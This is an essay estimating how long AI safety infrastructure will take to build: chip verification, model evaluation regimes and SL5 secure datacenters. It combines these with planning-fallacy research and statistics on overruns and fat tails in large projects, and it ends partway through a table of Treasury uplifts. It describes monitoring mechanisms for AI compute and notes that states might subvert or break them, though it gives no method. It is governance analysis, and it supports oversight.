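# How long AI safety infrastructure will take to build

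## What has to be built and what counts as late

AI safety infrastructure is the hardware, buildings, staff and law that governments and companies would need to keep advanced AI systems under control. Most of it does not yet exist at scale, but plans for managing the technology, from domestic rules to treaties between rival states, depend on at least three pieces of it: a way to check what AI chips are doing, institutions that can judge whether a model is safe enough, and datacenters that a hostile state cannot break into. Researchers have estimated how long each will take, but large projects usually finish later than their planners forecast, and AI capability is advancing independently of this work.

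### The three capacities

Compute verification means checking claims about how AI chips are used without having to trust the party that makes them. ("Compute" means processing power.) In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an inspector two tasks: confirming that the declared work on large clusters of chips is what the owner claims, and confirming that nobody is running undeclared work in a known or hidden datacenter. They list six sources of evidence. One is a set of security features inside the chip. Two are devices attached from outside: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power draw. The other three come from people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits its use is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Someone must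 analyse the data from the external devices without leaking it, so the scheme also needs small computing clusters that both sides have vetted and can guard. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count three components in an international AI agreement: the rules, an institution to enforce them, and the technical mechanisms. Their feasibility analysis covers only the mechanisms and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. An engineering estimate with that scope should not be read as the date of a working treaty.

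An evaluation regime is the set of tests, staff, access rights and rules by which outsiders judge whether an AI model is safe enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties for states that want to test each other's models. The testers must have the right model, the testing must not expose either side's secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. Hardware can help with the first two. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of a processor, can run only code that both parties have approved and hide the data from each of them. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, though a well-resourced state may be able to break it. Hardware can't ensure that the tests measure what matters, and Scher and Thiergart judged the science of evaluation to be in its early stages. Outsiders' access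 rights are also weak. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under statute. Its access therefore depends on developers continuing to agree.

Secure datacenters protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The most demanding target is Security Level 5 (SL5), security that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of what this would require. The network must have no outside connection, and the weights must sit in inner enclaves with a physical cap on how fast data can leave. The buildings must follow the US government's specifications for rooms that hold classified information,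 including shielding against stray radio signals. The chips must decrypt data only inside the processor. Staff must pass through five tiers of vetting, and suppliers must be assessed continuously. The draft leaves open whether a private employer can vet people well enough for this, or whether a government would have to step in.

### Four finishing points

"When will it be ready?" has at least four answers for any of these.

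A working prototype shows that a method works in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes work at this stage. It uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether the electric current flowing into a chip can confirm what the chip is doing.

A tested product has survived people who were trying hard to defeat it, and a factory can make it in quantity.

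A product is widely deployed when it is on most of the chips, or in most of the buildings, that matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that how much a monitoring system achieves depends on its coverage of the total stock of relevant chips. Nvidia's tool for checking the location of its chips, which relies partly on communication delays, is far from wide deployment. It covers more than 100,000 datacenter chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is roughly half of one percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counts worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate quoted in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). At the end of November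 2026, Nvidia told newer cloud companies outside the United States that they must run the tool, but gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Acceptance comes when the parties who must rely on the infrastructure actually do. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how monitoring can fail even when nobody has broken it, because states that think subversion likely enough will not rely on the readings for their security. They might then demand to see all of each other's workloads, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would forfeit the chips' economic value.

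These points can be far apart. Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a sealed box that attaches to an AI server and reports whether the server is helping to train a large model.

| Finishing point | What has happened | Date | Years from decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | The box recognises training on one rack in the company's laboratory | January 2029 | 2 |
| Tested product | Hired attackers fail to fool it, and a factory starts production | January 2031 | 4 |
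| Wide deployment | Nine in ten relevant servers carry one | January 2034 | 7 |
| Acceptance | Two rival governments rely on its readings under a treaty | January 2035 | 8 |

An engineer who calls this project two years away and a diplomat who calls it eight years away are both right. (The order need not be so tidy. Governments may well refuse to install a box that they have not already accepted.)

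Real estimates vary in the same way. Ansari reports an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. Including deployment therefore raises the estimate to between five and a half and eight years. Scher and Thiergart give two estimates for the FlexHEG, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations. One particular version could take less than two years to design and test, while designing and implementing the mechanism in general would take two to five.

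Ansari complains that the literature often describes proposals as equally ready when they are at very different stages, and offers a four-step scale to separate them. The scale helps, but its top step, "currently deployable", covers both functional prototypes and production systems, so a reader can't tell from the label which one exists. The scale also doesn't show whether anyone would rely on the result.

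### Lead time, need date and overrun

Lead time is the time between the decision to build something and its working use. The need date is the date by which a safeguard must work if it is to help. Subtract one from the other and the result is the latest date on which work can start:

latest start = need date − lead time

A single project can have both a long lead time and a short one. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Companies can meet the six-month target only if the slow work, such as building facilities, procuring hardware and developing the organisation, is already under way. Their first draft therefore concentrates on the requirements that companies must start preparing for years ahead.

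The date by which safety infrastructure is needed usually comes from forecasts of AI capability. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Other deadlines can matter too. Hardware controls are practical while a handful of firms make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari argues that this window is narrowing over about the same length of time as the controls would take to develop.

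Schedule overrun measures how late a project is:

schedule overrun = (actual duration ÷ estimated duration) − 1

If the company with the monitoring box forecast in January 2027 that acceptance would take four years, and it took eight, the overrun is 8 ÷ 4 − 1, or 100%. The overrun depends on the baseline, which is the date of the forecast used in the formula. By January 2031 the company has a tested product and forecasts that acceptance will take three more years, but it takes four. Measured from that date, the overrun is 33%, although the finishing date is the same.

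Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, respond to critics in the same dispute about cost. They measure overrun from the budget at the formal decision to build, while the critics preferred the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and on average shows a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that no single baseline is right. The contract budget suits someone judging contractors, while the budget at the decision shows whether the people who approved the project knew what they were approving. Anyone deciding today whether to fund a safeguard is in the same position as those approvers, so the baseline here should be the estimate at the decision. The finishing points must match too. Comparing the box's two-year prototype estimate with its eight-year acceptance date gives an "overrun" of 300%, even if nothing was late.

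Overrun moves the latest start date back:

latest start = need date − estimated lead time × (1 + overrun)

If a piece of infrastructure is needed by January 2031 and is estimated to take three years to build, work can start as late as January 2028. If the work overruns by 50%, it will take four and a half years and would have had to start by July 2026.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), written for the US defence research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even after considerable experience of missing their own schedules. They called this bias toward short estimates the planning fallacy. They thought wishful thinking explained some of it, but that it often occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating.

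They explain this by distinguishing singular information, which concerns the case at hand (this building, this contractor, this site), from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Planners rely mostly on singular information, breaking the project into parts and asking how each will go, so they underestimate the combined risk. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. With ten independent hazards at 10% each, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Adding some slack rarely fixes this, because planners anchor on their original estimate and add too little.

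Kahneman and Tversky offered their remedies as suggestions that nobody had yet systematically evaluated. The best-known experiments came seventeen years later, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were nearing the end of their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would submit their thesis, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

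The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best-guess date. Even the worst-case guess, 48.6 days on average, was too early for about half of them. The averages leave out four students who had not finished when the record-keeping stopped two semesters later, so they understate how long the group took. Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

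On those averages the overrun is 64%, but Buehler and colleagues counted days from the telephone call rather than from the start of the thesis. If the students had already worked for 200 days before the call (an invented figure), the overrun on the whole thesis would be about 9%.

Their other experiments looked for the cause. When students thought aloud while making a forecast, 71% of their thoughts were about how the plan would unfold, 3% about possible obstacles and 7% about past experience. Another experiment gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work, but this made little difference. The bias disappeared only in a group who also had to say what their history implied for this assignment. In that group, 60% finished by their predicted time, against 29% of students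 who had no such prompt. The typical size of the error, early or late, hardly changed (1.9 days against 1.8), so the prompt corrected the forecasts on average without making them more precise.

Deadlines can help people finish on time. Among 62 students with an external deadline for a piece of coursework, only 39% met their own forecast, but 81% met the deadline. The date by which safety infrastructure is needed is a poor substitute for such a deadline, because nobody announces or enforces it and forecasters disagree about when it falls.

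*Backward planning* surveys earlier research and reports that later work found the same underestimation across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. The experiments establish a mechanism for tasks such as student essays, but only the record of large projects can show whether it also operates at the scale of an international inspectorate.

### Inside and outside view

A forecast can take the inside view, which works from the steps of the plan itself, or the outside view, which works from the record of similar projects. *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman came to this distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years, with none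 above two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about comparable teams at the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others', recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He added that this team was slightly below average.

They carried on and finished the textbook eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and the textbook was never used, so in the terms set out above it was finished but never accepted.

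Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and no evidence for the outside view, which he defends on general grounds. A forecaster can use a well-chosen set of past cases to estimate roughly where the answer lies, and may find that the plan-based figure is far off. The difficult part is choosing the cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, grants that this is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. He also distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, where promoters understate costs to win approval. Researchers who estimate the timing of AI safeguards have no contract to win, but many want governments to try to build them, which could also bias their estimates.

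### The argument for expecting late safeguards

These pieces combine into an argument.

1. Present dates for safety infrastructure are mostly inside-view estimates.
2. Such estimates are usually too short, and sometimes very much so.
3. Safety infrastructure resembles the projects that supply the evidence for this.
4. Capability timelines do not slip by as much.

Therefore the safeguards will tend to arrive after their need dates, unless work starts earlier or something simpler stands in.

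The conclusion also assumes that the schedule has too little slack to absorb the overrun. If planners expect a safeguard in two years and nobody needs it for ten, it can take twice as long as forecast and still be ready in time. The argument is therefore strongest when the estimated completion date is close to the date the safeguard is needed.

Premise 1 looks sound for the estimates in circulation. Scher and Thiergart assessed the technology mechanism by mechanism, assuming political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and say they have low confidence in most of the results. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that verifying rules on datacenter AI is possible within a few years "if serious efforts are made", so their forecast applies only if those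 efforts begin. A reasonable objection is that the planning fallacy concerns people's predictions about their *own* projects, and most of these researchers will not build the things they write about. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish, the predicted dates were too late. But those observers also made more use of the other person's track record than people did when predicting for themselves, and a list of components with a number of years beside each contains no track record.

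Premise 2 rests on the record of large projects, including how common very long delays were. Premise 3 is easier to challenge, because Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record to consult. A secure datacenter is surely not unique in this way, since it is a building with known specifications, but a verification regime between rival powers might be, so the premise could hold for one and fail for the other.

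As for premise 4, capability projects have lead times too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that scaling will slow because AI companies now have to build large datacenters and expand chip factories to continue it. Some forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier. About three months after AI Futures published its model, one of its forecasters moved the median date for an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. That is a revised forecast and not a completed project, so it shows little about slippage by itself. It may matter more that a verification regime needs every necessary party to accept it, so any one of them can delay it, whereas a delay at one AI company need not postpone a capability that a competitor could reach first.

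The exception in the conclusion also has concrete examples. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could be in place in about a year. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement but are uncertain how effective they would be. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection of datacenters can often replace technology that does not yet exist. This would save years of engineering, but a government would have to let a rival's inspectors in, and Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume that consent rather than forecast it.

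## How late large projects finish, and how fat the tail is

Premise 2 is that plan-based estimates are usually too short, and sometimes far too short. Averages can settle the first claim. The second depends on the tail of the distribution, where the worst projects lie, and on whether that tail is fat, meaning that extreme results are far more common than under a normal curve. The largest studies of such tails cover IT projects and mostly measure cost rather than time, which makes them less useful for estimating when a safeguard will arrive.

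### One IT project in six

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the plans of 1,471 IT projects with their results. The average cost overrun was 27%, but for one in six projects, the average overrun was 200% in cost and almost 70% in schedule.

*Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) drew 1,180 of its projects from the forms that US federal agencies file with the White House budget office. Another 149 came from reports by American and British government auditors, and 142 came from 20 private organisations, of about 200 the researchers approached. The baseline was the estimate at the time of the decision to go ahead.

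Each source has its own bias. Auditors may well prefer to examine projects in trouble. Organisations that keep good records and agree to share them probably manage projects better than most. The researchers counted a federal project as finished once it had spent 90% of its budget, so some may have entered the sample before their worst months, while any that finished on less than 90% were left out. These biases push in different directions, and their net effect is hard to judge.

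Flyvbjerg and Budzier picked out the one project in six by cost overrun, so the figure of almost 70% is the average delay of projects with runaway budgets. It isn't the average delay of the most delayed projects, which may be different ones.

| | All projects | Projects over budget | Cost outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 27% | 70% | 197% |
| Average schedule overrun | 55% | 60% | 68% |

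The cost outliers' average cost overrun is seven times the sample average, but their average delay is only about 1.2 times the sample average. Since they make up 17% of the sample, the other projects must have averaged about 8% under budget and 52% late. A minority of projects therefore produced the cost overrun, while the average delay was almost as long among the other projects.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The median project finished on budget but took 24% longer than planned. The typical cost outlier went 130% over budget and took 41% longer than planned.

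Other researchers have found shorter delays. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite a review of ten software surveys with a schedule overrun of 22%, and a survey of 412 project managers in which two out of three projects had overruns of about 7%. They object that such surveys rely on the memories of managers, who have reason to remember their own projects favorably. That objection seems fair, although it does not explain every low figure.

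As with costs, measuring from a later baseline makes delays look shorter. In May 1996 a British welfare agency and the Post Office ordered a computer system for paying benefits. By the end of that year they had extended the planned development time from seven months to twelve, so a delay measured from the revised plan would leave out the five added months.

### Half over budget, nine in ten over something

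*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a much larger database. The database holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Among IT projects, 18% overran their budgets by more than 50%, and their average overrun was 447%.

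The 91.5% figure combines lateness and overspending, but a later paper lets us roughly separate them. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that 5,596 of the 11,011 projects whose costs could be compared with their budgets, or 51%, went over budget. If the two figures describe similar projects, about 40% of all projects kept to their budgets but finished late, which would make lateness considerably more common than overspending.

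The 447% figure shows how much an average can depend on its tail. If 18% of projects overrun by 447%, they add 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. The average in the 2026 paper is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in under budget on average. A planner who added 73% to every IT budget would give most projects too much money and the worst ones far too little.

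### What a fat tail means for a project that is already late

As an invented example, suppose planners expect a safeguard to take four years, while similar projects take a median of five years and nine in ten finish within eight. Many distributions fit that median and 90th percentile but imply very different durations for the slowest tenth of projects.

A normal distribution arises when many small independent influences add up, and its tail thins out extremely fast. In a lognormal distribution the influences multiply, so the curve stretches further toward long durations. A Pareto distribution, or power law, has a fatter tail than either:

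chance of lasting longer than x = (m ÷ x)^a, for x above m

Here m is the point where the tail begins and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a fatter tail. When a is 2, doubling the duration divides the chance that a project lasts that long by four.

| Curve | Chance of passing 16 years | Expected total if unfinished at 8 years | Expected total if unfinished at 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
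| Normal | about 1 in 770,000 | 9.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Lognormal | about 1 in 1,300 | 9.6 years | 17.8 years |
| Pareto beyond 8 years, a = 2 | 1 in 40 | 16 years | 32 years |

On the normal curve, the expected wait shrinks as the project ages, from 1.1 years to about half a year. On the lognormal curve, it grows slightly, from 1.6 to 1.8 years. On the Pareto curve, it doubles from 8 to 16 years, so the longer a project has already been delayed, the more further delay we should expect.

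The Pareto figures follow from a short calculation. Once a project has passed time t, its chance of lasting beyond some later time x is (t ÷ x)^a. Adding up that chance over all later times gives the expected remaining wait, which is t ÷ (a − 1) if a is above 1. Adding the time already spent gives:

expected total = a × t ÷ (a − 1)

With a = 2, the expected total is 2t. This is an average, and a few very long projects pull it up. The median total is t × 2^(1/a), so half of the projects still unfinished at eight years would be done by about 11.3 years.

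If a is 1 or less, the expected total duration is infinite. When a = 1, half of the projects that have reached t finish before 2t, a quarter finish between 2t and 4t, an eighth between 4t and 8t, and so on. Each group has half as many projects as the one before, but they take twice as long, so every group adds the same amount to the average. The groups continue forever, so the average is infinite, though the median is only 2t.

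Every real project ends eventually, if only because money or patience runs out, but an infinite mean makes the average of past projects a poor guide, because that average tends to keep rising as researchers add more cases. Forecasts from such a record have to use medians and other percentiles instead.

### Fitting a power law to IT costs

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, tested whether IT costs follow a power law. They collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. About half the projects came from firms, and the rest from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates.

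Following a standard procedure, they first estimated the power-law exponent for all projects over budget. Then they tried different starting points for the tail and chose twice the budget, where the curve lay closest to the data. They resampled the data 5,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. They also tested the data against a power law and found no detectable difference. A lognormal curve fitted worse.

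They report an exponent of 2.3 for the density curve, which gives the relative likelihood of each value. The exponent for the chance of *exceeding* a value is one lower, so the tail exponent a is 1.3. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) explains this conversion for the cost of power cuts. By the formula above, a project that has already cost twice its budget is expected to end up costing 4.3 times what it has cost so far, or almost nine times its budget.

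That estimate is sensitive to the exponent, which averaged 1.35 in the resampling, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The multiplier falls from 4.3 to 2.3 if the exponent is two standard deviations above that average, and the expected cost is infinite if it is two below, because the exponent is then less than 1.

The exponent also depends on where the tail starts. It falls below 1 when the tail is taken to start between about seven and 19 times the budget. On that basis, Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the average IT cost overrun does not exist, which is a strong conclusion to draw from perhaps a hundred projects. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists IT overruns among its examples of infinite means, but it cites their research, so it adds no independent support.

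In the 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a tail exponent of 0.97 for a mix of 19 project types, with IT making up slightly more than half of the projects. Their 2022 fit to all over-budget IT projects gave 2.2. Perhaps the exponents differ because the two fits start the tail in different places. An exponent of 0.97 is very close to the line between a finite and an infinite mean, and the 2026 paper gives no margin of error for it. The fat tail in costs seems well established, but the exact exponent does not.

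In an earlier paper, *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg fitted an exponent of 2.1 by a rough manual method and wrongly advised managers that a project 20% over budget at its halfway point should expect to end 540% over. They got this by raising 20 to the power 2.1, but the same calculation with 20% written as 0.2 gives about 3%. The exponent describes how common overruns of different sizes are across many projects, not how one project's overrun grows.

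Self-selection could have biased the 2022 sample, since only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers contacted agreed to take part. The federal agencies' projects are good evidence against such a bias, because agencies could not simply decline a freedom of information request, and the tail of their projects did not differ significantly from that of the firms' projects.

A more serious concern for anyone planning an inspectorate is that the projects in the sample were mostly small. The median budget was about $700,000, and the largest overrun was on a $1,500 job that ended up costing $425,000. The researchers found similar tails when they split the sample into three groups by size, but even the top group includes many projects of a few million dollars.

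Independent replication would also help. The figures from 2011 to 2026 all come from one overlapping group of researchers who built their own database, partly from records that firms shared with them. In the 2026 paper, they ask other researchers to test the findings on other data.

### How one fault spreads

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT project costs follow a power law because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one forces changes in others. They compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many clusters of trees stand next to each other.

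They simulated a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half of the components had no links to others. Most of the rest had between one and five, but one had 25 and another had 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units. Every component linked to it then overran by the same amount, as did every component linked to those, and so on to the end of the chain. After 5,000 runs, they could not statistically distinguish the tail of the total costs from a power law with an exponent of 1.5.

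The simulation shows that spreading faults *can* produce such a tail, but it is weak evidence that they do so in real projects, because the simulated projects overran far more than real ones. The power law appeared only among projects that cost more than about 29 times their budget. Roughly one in six simulated projects overran that much, while the curve fitted to real projects implies about one in 300. The researchers suggest that managers' efforts to contain overruns may achieve little, since the simulation left out such efforts and still produced a similar curve. But the curves are similar only in shape, and the difference in how often these overruns occur implies that something in real projects stops most faults from spreading as far as they do in the simulation.

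Construction schedules offer a clue about what that might be. Planners often leave spare time, called free float, between one activity and the next. A delay shorter than the float goes no further, while a longer one makes the next activity late too. Whether delays die out or multiply depends on the chance p that a delay passes to a given dependent activity and the average number k of activities that depend directly on each one. A late activity makes p × k others late on average. If that product is below 1, the chain tends to stop, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The threshold is therefore p = 1 ÷ k. If four activities depend directly on each one, delays can spread through the whole project once p exceeds a quarter.

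*Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) tested this on real construction projects and found that less than 1% of those below the threshold had an overall delay. *Local network growth* (2026) describes the same data, which cover 77 projects worth more than $10 billion. It finds that the critical path, the chain of activities that sets the finishing date, contains only a small share of the activities in large projects, and that its size is almost unrelated to how often delays occur. A manager who guards against delays only on the critical path may therefore miss most of the risk.

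Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides studied 14 large projects in *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (2020) and found that trouble in one activity could affect others up to four steps later. In the projects that went badly, the largest deviations were in activities that many others depended on. These studies are better evidence than the simulation for the general idea that faults spread, and they concern time rather than money. They do not show how fat the resulting tail of delays is.

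### The tail of delay

The best direct evidence on delay is a table near the end of the 2022 paper. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had estimated and actual durations for 962 of their IT projects, and they fitted a power law to the delays as well. After the same conversion, the tail exponent is 2.3 for delay and 1.3 for cost.

Among projects that cost at least double their budget, the fitted curve implies that about one in eight costs at least ten times its budget. Among projects that take at least double their planned time, only about one in 40 takes at least ten times as long as planned. If the safeguard with a four-year plan is still unfinished after eight years, the exponent for delay gives an expected total of about 14 years. Using the exponent for cost would wrongly give 35.

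The tail of delay is still fat by ordinary standards. It starts at 8% over schedule, and about a quarter of the projects beyond that point would take more than twice their planned time. Its exponent of 2.3 is close to the 2.63 that the 2026 paper gives for the *costs* of solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider predictable and manageable.

A power law may not be the right curve for delay. The 2022 paper also describes work by Todd Little, who examined 106 software projects at one company. On average they took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took nearly seven times as long, but Little concluded that the delays followed a lognormal distribution. Failing to reject a power law with 962 projects is modest evidence that delays follow one. The choice of curve matters a good deal, because moving from a Pareto curve to a lognormal one in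 the worked example above cut the expected total at eight years from 16 years to less than ten.

*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023) tries to derive the tail of delay from theory and gets a much fatter tail. It uses 118 construction schedules from the database of the company Nodes & Links and assumes that delays to single activities are lognormal, as earlier data suggested. A project's delay is then roughly the largest delay among its activities. Vazquez concludes that the chance of a delay longer than z is proportional to 1/z for large z, which would make the tail exponent 1 and the average delay infinite.

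There are two reasons to doubt this. By a standard result in extreme value theory, the largest of many lognormal delays follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a much thinner tail and a finite average. The model's forecasts also look wrong. It gives one project a 95% chance of finishing at least 13 years late, and another a 95% chance of finishing at least 42 years late. Vazquez did not compare these forecasts with the actual finish dates. By comparison, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports preliminary results in which dams ran 45% over schedule on average.

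One useful criticism in Vazquez is that the usual practice of expressing delay as a percentage of planned duration assumes that delay grows in proportion to the plan, which nobody has justified. The public-sector IT projects lasted about three years on average, so applying their percentages to an eight-year verification programme is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

Delay probably has a thinner tail than cost because costs add up across a project, while delays in parallel work overlap. If the sealed enclosure and the software for a chip monitor are each six months late, the monitor may be only six months late, but its maker has to pay both teams for six extra months. The 2022 paper's result for effort, the labour that a project uses, fits this explanation. The tail exponent for effort is 1.6, much nearer to that for cost than to that for delay, though it rests on only 158 projects.

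Managers can also spend money to protect a date. The Olympic Games are the extreme case, because the opening date is fixed. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) finds that every Games has gone over budget, by 159% on average, partly because organisers cannot accept a delay to limit costs, as other large projects do. A project's cost overrun is therefore an unreliable guide to how late it finished.

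Cost overrun is only a loose guide to delay. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the two tend to be highly correlated, and a project far over budget is likely to be late, but the size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other. Flyvbjerg reports that in large construction projects each extra year of work goes with 4.64 percentage points of additional cost overrun. Using that relationship to infer delay from cost would turn a 200% cost overrun into a delay of 43 years. Forecasts should use schedule data directly, even though there is far less of it. With the average schedule overrun of 55% from the 1,471 projects, a four-year plan becomes about 6.2 years.

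Even the schedule data leave out many of the worst cases. The 2022 sample excludes cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record how those would have ended. Such a sample would miss the British benefits system, which its sponsors abandoned in May 1999, when the latest forecast put it three years late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite cancellation rates of 13% to 29% from the software researcher Capers Jones's data. Only about 11% of the projects in the 2022 sample cost more than twice their budget, so the missing projects could outnumber those in the measured cost tail. Leaving them out may not distort a study of spending much, since cancellation stops the bills. But a cancelled safeguard never works, so the omission matters more for a forecast of when a safeguard will be working.

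## Which past projects are fair comparisons

Premise 3 is that safety infrastructure resembles the past projects that provide the evidence on delays. Much of that evidence comes from IT projects, but a chip monitor is also a manufactured product, a secure datacenter is also a building, and a treaty inspectorate is also a new public body. Different kinds of projects have run late by very different amounts, so the choice of comparison can change a forecast by years.

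### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects a plan-based estimate by the distribution of overruns in a set of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.
2. Obtain the distribution of results in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

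Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, compiled such distributions for the UK's Department for Transport. Among 133 railway projects, half finished no more than 20% late, and four in five finished no more than 61% late. Placing a new railway in the distribution is then a multiplication:

corrected duration = planned duration × (1 + overrun at the chosen percentile)

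A railway planned to take five years has roughly an even chance of opening within six years, and a four-in-five chance of opening within eight. Planners who can tolerate some delay might allow six years. If the project were a safeguard that would be useless if finished late, they should allow eight or more.

The forecaster doesn't try to predict which strike or design fault will cause the delay. That is the method's strength, but it also means a careful plan gets the same uplift as a careless one.

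### Whether it improves forecasts

The most encouraging result comes from Britain, where the Treasury made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large transport projects approved after the change. On average they cost 5% more than budgeted, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects from before it.

However, the earlier 50 projects covered public procurement in general, and the later budgets already included an allowance for overrun. This allowance lowers the average overrun even if forecasters are no better at telling good projects from bad ones. After 2003, individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

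Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners did not use the method. Their overruns averaged 8%, compared with 5% in Britain, but the results varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap. Park found a statistically significant difference only after raising the British budgets to the higher level of certainty that American rules require, and that adjustment by itself reduces the British overruns.

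*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and finds that the method has a mostly favourable record, with important exceptions. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method beat conventional estimates early in a project, but regression did better once the design was complete. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its forecasts were already good. Across 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones.

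*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even though its planners had used the method. One failure is weak evidence against a method meant to be right only on average. The more troubling part is Themsen's explanation that everyone who helps produce an estimate, including the people who apply the correction, pushes it in some direction.

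Nearly all of this evidence concerns cost. Park notes that the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, so we can't tell from the British experience whether the method improves forecasts of time. Oxford Global Projects cites one comparison, on construction projects, in which the method forecast both cost and time well.

Almost all the evidence is also about engineering. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness in any other field. Oxford Global Projects describes a study of 399 political forecasters that comes closest to an exception. Those trained in probabilistic reasoning made more accurate forecasts, and using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement. This is some reason to use the method for a question such as when two governments will accept an inspection system,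 though forecasting a political event differs from scheduling a project.

### The Treasury's uplifts for time

A planner with no data can use official uplifts. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives these percentages to add to an estimate:

| Project type | Works duration, lower to upper | Capital cost, lower to upper |
|---|---|---|
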